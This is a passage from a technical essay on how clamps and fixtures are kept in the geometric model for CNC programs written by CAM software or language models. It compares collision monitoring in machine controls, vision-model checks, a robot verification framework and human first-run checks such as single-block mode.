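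Other software also relies on the user for this information. In RhinoCAM, according to MecSoft's *Fixtures per Setup*, the user assigns fixtures to each setup and specifies how far the tool must stay from them, and the software then adds retracts automatically. If the user assigned the clamp and set a distance of 5 mm, the tool would have to cross the two-hole plate at Z20 or higher. If the user assigned the clamp to the wrong setup, the software would not add retracts to clear it. Autodesk's *Setup and Buy Your Workholding with the 5th Axis Workholding Intelligence Add-In* likewise describes the user choosing vise models and inserting them to check reach and clearance.

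Autodesk advises users to include the process, material, tolerances and machine limits in manufacturing prompts, but its advice doesn't cover what holds the part. The confirmation step doesn't make up for this omission, because a user who reads "create a drilling operation for both holes" has nothing to object to.

### What the extra preparation buys

A chatbot can write G-code from one sentence, such as "drill two 6 mm holes, 10 mm deep, at X6 Y10 and X6 Y50." CAM software first needs a part model and a defined setup. For two holes, entering these may take longer than writing the twelve lines of G-code by hand. Computing also takes time. *MillBill* needed an average of 16 minutes per part, including 12 to generate and check toolpaths, though its parts were much more complicated than a plate with two holes.

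Much of this preparation supplies facts that the sentence left out. CAM software can't compute a path without a part model or a tool, whereas a chatbot can guess the missing details. Unfortunately, the software will still compute a path if the user leaves out the clamp.

Language models could make the preparation much quicker. If also given the plate's size, a model could build the solid and, through a connection to the CAM software, create the setup and the drilling operation. It could then prompt the user to say what holds the plate. If the user gave the clamp's position and height, the model could add a box of that size, and the software would work out how the tool should cross it. The user would get most of the benefits of CAM by typing two or three sentences. Neither *MillBill* nor the software makers report testing this with clamps.

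Having the model write G-code directly still makes sense for a quick job on an existing part that has no CAD file. If the job has two holes and one clamp, a person can check in a few seconds whether the tool crosses high enough to clear the clamp. Checking a 10,000-line program this way is unrealistic, but programs of that length normally come from CAM software.

### Errors that remain

Exact toolpaths remove arithmetic mistakes, but they can't make an unsuitable operation safe. If nobody gives *MillBill* the stock for the two-hole plate, it assumes an extra 2 mm on each side and 1 mm on top, so its plan would probably start by facing the top. The clamp sits on that surface, so the face mill would hit it at cutting feed. No retract height would prevent this, because the operation has to cover the area under the clamp. A machinist would hold the plate by its sides for this job. CAM software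 with the clamp in its model could avoid the collision, but it would leave part of the surface uncut.

The operator can also set the work zero in the wrong place. *MillBill* puts the origin at the corner of the finished part, which in this example lies 2 mm inside the edges of the stock. If the operator set the zero at the corner of the stock instead, every cut would shift by 2 mm in X and Y. The left and front faces would keep their raw surface, and the error could carry over when the operator turned the part for the next setup.

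| Error | Simulation of part and stock | Simulation that also includes the clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Hole drilled too deep | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Drill crosses the clamp at Z5 | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Facing pass runs through the clamp | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Holder touches the clamp | Misses it | Reveals it only if the holder is modelled too |
| Operator sets the wrong work zero | Misses it | Misses it |

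This kind of geometry doesn't capture some faults. *MillBill* plans threads but doesn't simulate them, so a badly cut thread would not lower its score. It also ignores vibration and tool bending, which can put a part out of tolerance even when the programmed path is exact. MAKA models how the blade bends, but its prediction depends on how stiffly the fixture holds the blade, so it too needs a correct description of the setup.

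## Keeping the geometric model true to the real setup

Coordinates in a prompt, collision checkers and CAM software protect only against obstacles in the geometric model of the setup. If a clamp's real position differs from its position in that model, a program can pass every check and still break the drill against the clamp.

### A clamp that has moved

The clamp in the file reaches X12 and Z15. Both safe versions of the two-hole program clear it, one by crossing over it at Z20 and the other by going around it at X20. But the operator may have since moved the clamp by 8 mm, or swapped it for one that reaches Z22.

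| Change to the real clamp | Over the clamp at Z20 | Around the clamp at X20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clears by 5 mm | Clears by 5 mm |
| 8 mm to the right | Clears by 5 mm | Hits, with a 3 mm overlap |
| 8 mm towards the second hole | Crosses safely, then comes down on the clamp | Hits the clamp's side on the way to the second hole |
| Taller, reaching Z22 | Hits, 2 mm below the top | Clears by 5 mm |

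The crossing at Z20 still clears the clamp after any sideways shift, because the clamp's height hasn't changed. But each hole has only 7 mm of free space beside it, so an 8 mm shift along Y puts the clamp's edge 1 mm into the drill's path. At the second hole, the drill would come down on that edge at cutting feed. If the clamp had moved towards the first hole instead, N50 would drive the drill into it at rapid speed.

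The holder can also hit the taller clamp. In the sample prompt, the drill extends 30 mm below a holder with a 20 mm radius. That holder would touch the clamp during N60, before the crossing, with 2 mm of the first hole still to drill.

A larger safety margin can't compensate for the 8 mm shift, because any margin above 7 mm would block both holes. A person or a device has to measure the clamp's actual position.

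### Matching the model to the machine

Many operators find the work zero with a touch probe, a stylus in the spindle that signals the control when it touches something. Measuring the work zero again corrects the program's position if the whole vise has moved with the plate in it. But if only the clamp has moved, the work zero comes out the same as before, so the program still lines up with the plate and the tool hits the clamp.

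Some controls can measure the fixture as well. The procedure in HEIDENHAIN's *TNC7 User's Manual Setup and Program Run* (2024), for a milling control, starts from a 3D model of the fixture. The operator moves the model roughly into place on the screen, and the probe then touches the real fixture. On a vise, it touches the fixed jaw once from above, once along X and twice along Y. The second Y touch gives the rotation, and a fifth touch serves as a check. After each touch, the control shifts the model and estimates how far the model still is from the real vise.

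HEIDENHAIN warns that the control can't identify differences between the model and the real fixture. If the probe touches the top of the taller clamp, the control moves the 15 mm model up by 7 mm, which puts the model's top at the correct height, Z22. But the operator can leave the Z axis out of the measurement, an option intended for clamping systems with a fixed reference position. The model's top then stays at Z15, and the control allows the crossing at Z20. In either case, the control would not detect a bolt that is missing from the model.

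A mismatch in units can also make the model wrong. The control reads 3D files in millimetres even when the program uses inches, so a clamp drawn in inches would shrink to about a twenty-fifth of its size. The clamp on the two-hole plate would be 0.6 mm tall.

Once an operator has measured a fixture, the control can save it for reuse. A program can load the saved file with the command FIXTURE SELECT. HEIDENHAIN advises shops with CAM software to have the postprocessor output the fixture arrangement. The program then specifies the fixture setup, which ordinary G-code doesn't allow.

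STEP-NC, an international standard intended to replace G-code, describes a job as operations on features of the part, such as drilling a particular hole, and leaves the axis movements to the machine's controller. Its data model also has optional entries for the raw stock, clamping positions and areas that the tool must avoid. These would give a language model or a checker much more information about the setup than a short G-code program does. But if someone moved a clamp, the entries would still show its old position until somebody updated them.

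A camera can reveal a clamp that isn't in any file, which a probe would not measure unless it was programmed to touch it. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026), an article in American Machinist, describes work by the machine builder Chiron and the software supplier ModuleWorks to put simulation and collision avoidance into the control. A camera views the machine's working area before machining starts. The article presents the companies' technology and is not an independent test of it.

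A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, might be able to inspect such pictures. In one task from *FORGE* (2026), a set of manufacturing tests for these models, the model is given three pictures of a correctly assembled CNC fixture and must identify which part in a fourth picture is extra or the wrong type. A model that does this well might notice the taller clamp. But it could get a perfect score without being able to notice the 8 mm shift, because the shifted setup would still have the right parts.

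### Collision monitoring in the control

The machine's control can make the last automatic check by monitoring for collisions while the machine runs. Not every machine has this feature. HEIDENHAIN (2026) lists it as an option in its TNC7 brochure, and Siemens requires a licence for it.

Siemens' *SINUMERIK ONE Monitoring and compensating* (2023) explains the method. The machine builder or user encloses the machine's parts and tools in simple shapes or 3D models, called protection areas, and specifies which pairs to monitor. The control repeatedly calculates the distance between the areas in each pair. If a line of the program would bring them closer than a set clearance, the control stops before that line. When an operator moves the axes by hand, the control stops the movement instead.

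HEIDENHAIN's version slows the axes before stopping them, displays the names of the two objects on the screen, and then allows only movements that take the objects further apart. In the original two-hole program, it would stop the drill before the drill reached the clamp, if the clamp was in the model.

The required distance varies. HEIDENHAIN (2015), the manual for an older control, gives a limit of 5 mm while a program runs, and HEIDENHAIN (2017) gives 2 mm for manual movement. On the TNC7, the machine builder can set the distance. With a 5 mm limit, the crossing at Z20 would only just pass. If the clamp had shifted 3 mm towards a hole, the control would stop the program even though the drill would miss the clamp by 4 mm.

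Monitoring in the machine's control can catch a setup mistake that office simulation misses. If the operator mistakenly sets the work zero at the centre of the plate, the drill may come down on a vise jaw behind it, but the simulation uses the correct zero and shows no collision. The control uses the machine's actual axis positions, so it stops the drill if its model has the jaw in the right place.

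A wrong tool length is different, because the control uses the same number for the cut and the collision check. If the drill sticks out 6 mm further than the tool table records, a crossing programmed at Z20 puts the tip at Z14, 1 mm below the top of the original clamp, but the control still calculates a gap of 5 mm.

The manuals describe several other gaps:

- **Missing objects.** Siemens says that the control can't monitor anything that isn't in the model, and that the operator remains responsible for collision-free movement.
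- **The workpiece.** HEIDENHAIN's monitoring doesn't automatically include it. If N70 raised the drill only to Z-1, the control would let N80 drag it sideways through the plate.
- **Lag.** Siemens calculates distances from commanded positions. The real axes trail behind, by 2.5 mm in the earlier example of a rapid move, and the user has to allow for this in the clearance.
- **Sudden movements.** The control can't predict some movements that come from outside the program. It stops the axes as soon as it detects the danger, but the braking distance may be too long.
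- **Tool numbering.** Siemens does not support tool configurations based on H numbers, so a program with a line like N50, which contains G43 H01, might run without this protection.
- **Cancelled measurements.** If an operator cancels HEIDENHAIN's fixture measurement, the control stops monitoring that fixture and any that the operator had set up before. It does display a warning.

Newer systems close some of these gaps. A supplier's account in ETMM's *CNC control* describes a system that receives about one second of future position data from the control and tracks the material already removed from the workpiece. At 15 m a minute, the machine travels 250 mm in one second, which is ample warning for a clamp 7 mm away. Siemens sells a similar system that checks the control's calculated moves on a digital twin and can stop the real machine before it carries them out. According to Industry Insider's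 *Comprehensive real-time protection for CNC machine tools thanks to a digital twin* (2026), a promotional article, it protects both the machine's structure and the components involved in the machining.

Most of these descriptions come from companies that sell the systems. In an academic paper, *Development of Online Real-Time Collision Free Machining Using Simulation with CNC Openness*, Hida, Asano and colleagues (2015) describe a system they built for cases that an earlier simulation couldn't have covered because somebody defines or changes the machining by hand. There seems to be no independent count of how many collisions such monitoring prevents or misses in ordinary workshops.

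### Reading the machine's screen

A language model could also check a program against the state of the machine, as GPT-4.1 did with 16 lathe programs and screenshots in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*. The model had to read the collet light and two lights that show whether the X and Z axes have found their reference positions. It also had to judge whether the G-code was valid and compatible with the machine's state.

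The researchers tried the task with and without seven worked examples, and with and without a close-up of the lights. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 16:

| Question | No examples | No examples, close-up | Seven examples | Seven examples, close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the collet clamped? | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Has X found its reference? | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Has Z found its reference? | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
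| Is the G-code valid? | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Do program and machine state agree? | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The examples helped with most questions but made the model much worse at reading the collet light. That light matters most for safety because a loose workpiece can fly out of a lathe. The collet was clamped in nine of the 16 screenshots, so a program that always answered "clamped" would have scored higher than the model did with examples. The researchers suggest that the collet light's different size and appearance may explain the lack of improvement.

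These scores come from 16 cases and one older model, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Most of the planted errors were syntax errors, such as G00 and G01 on the same line or an F with no number after it. None involved a toolpath through an obstacle.

A picture is probably the wrong input for the indicator lights, because the control already has their states as electronic signals. Ordinary software could compare those signals with the program without misreading a light. A vision model would be more useful for things that have no signal, such as a clamp bolted down by hand.

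### Programs for spaces that are only partly known

Robots often have to work without a complete map. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system for a wheeled household robot with an arm. A language model writes the program in a simple command language. VeBot checks the grammar and order of the commands, then compares each command with the current map just before the robot carries it out.

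The map distinguishes free, occupied and unknown space. If a command would cause a collision, VeBot sends the language model an error message. If the destination is in unknown space, VeBot first sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known part of the map, updates the map from there, and then checks the command again.

In simulation, VeBot completed more than 88% of 35 tasks with each of five language models, while no competing method reached 60%. On a real robot in a single room, it completed 12 of 15 tasks with the smallest model and 14 with GPT-4o, while no other method completed more than eight. The map check isn't the only possible reason for VeBot's higher scores, because VeBot also gave the models an easier language and clearer error messages, while the other methods used Python. Nie and colleagues didn't test these parts separately.

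The label for unknown space would be worth copying, because Lee's checker has none and would treat the space inside an unmodelled clamp as empty. With that label, a checker could reject N80 until somebody confirmed that the drill's path was clear. The rejection could also prompt a language model to ask what holds the plate.

VeBot's way of exploring carries over less well to a mill. Its robot can look around with a laser scanner and a depth camera as it drives. A mill with a touch probe measures one point at a time, and chips and coolant can block a camera's view once cutting starts, so most of the exploring would have to happen before the program runs. That would be enough for a clamp that stays put, but not for one that shifts during cutting. VeBot doesn't yet handle unexpected changes during a task either, and Nie and colleagues leave those to future work.

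### Human checks before the first cut

A machinist standing at the machine can compare the program with the real clamp, whatever the file contains. HEIDENHAIN advises operators to test a program in single-block mode even when collision monitoring is on, because it doesn't monitor the workpiece. In this mode, the control stops after each line until the operator presses start.

With the Z22 clamp on the table, the machine would stop after N70 with the drill at Z20. Without the time pressure of a continuous run, the operator could read that N80 goes straight to Y50, bend down, and see that the tip is lower than the top of the clamp. Pressing start 10,000 times for a long program is impractical, so this check suits the first approach of each tool and the moves between cuts.

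Turning down the rapid speed gives the operator more time to react, though only about half a second at 5%, as calculated earlier. It also limits the damage, because at a twentieth of the speed the machine's moving parts have a four-hundredth of the kinetic energy. The motors still keep pushing until the control stops them.

In a dry run above the part, the operator leaves the plate and clamp in place and raises the whole program, for example by 50 mm. This reveals large errors. If the work zero is at the centre of the plate, the drill visibly moves to a point behind the back edge. Small errors are too hard to judge by eye. The drill would pass 48 mm above the taller clamp, so without the 50 mm offset it would hit the clamp. To detect this, the operator would have to stop the drill over the clamp and measure the gap. The 1 mm overlap from the shifted clamp would be just as easy to miss.

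Lee wants to remove this kind of supervision, writing that the correction loop "guarantees physical safety without relying on human-in-the-loop validation". Yet the procedure still needs a user to describe the task and the workspace, though only at the start and possibly from an office far from the machine. If nobody checks the table afterwards, the loop can prove a program safe for the clamp described in the file and then send it to a machine with a different clamp.

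Nobody has to watch every part, though. If the fixture stays bolted in place, the machinist can learn a lot about the next hundred parts from a careful first run. The machinist has to repeat the check when somebody changes a clamp, a tool or the work zero, but a machine could do part of it. For the two-hole plate, three slow touches with a probe, one on top of the clamp and one on each side that faces a hole, would be enough to detect both the 8 mm shift towards a hole and the taller clamp.
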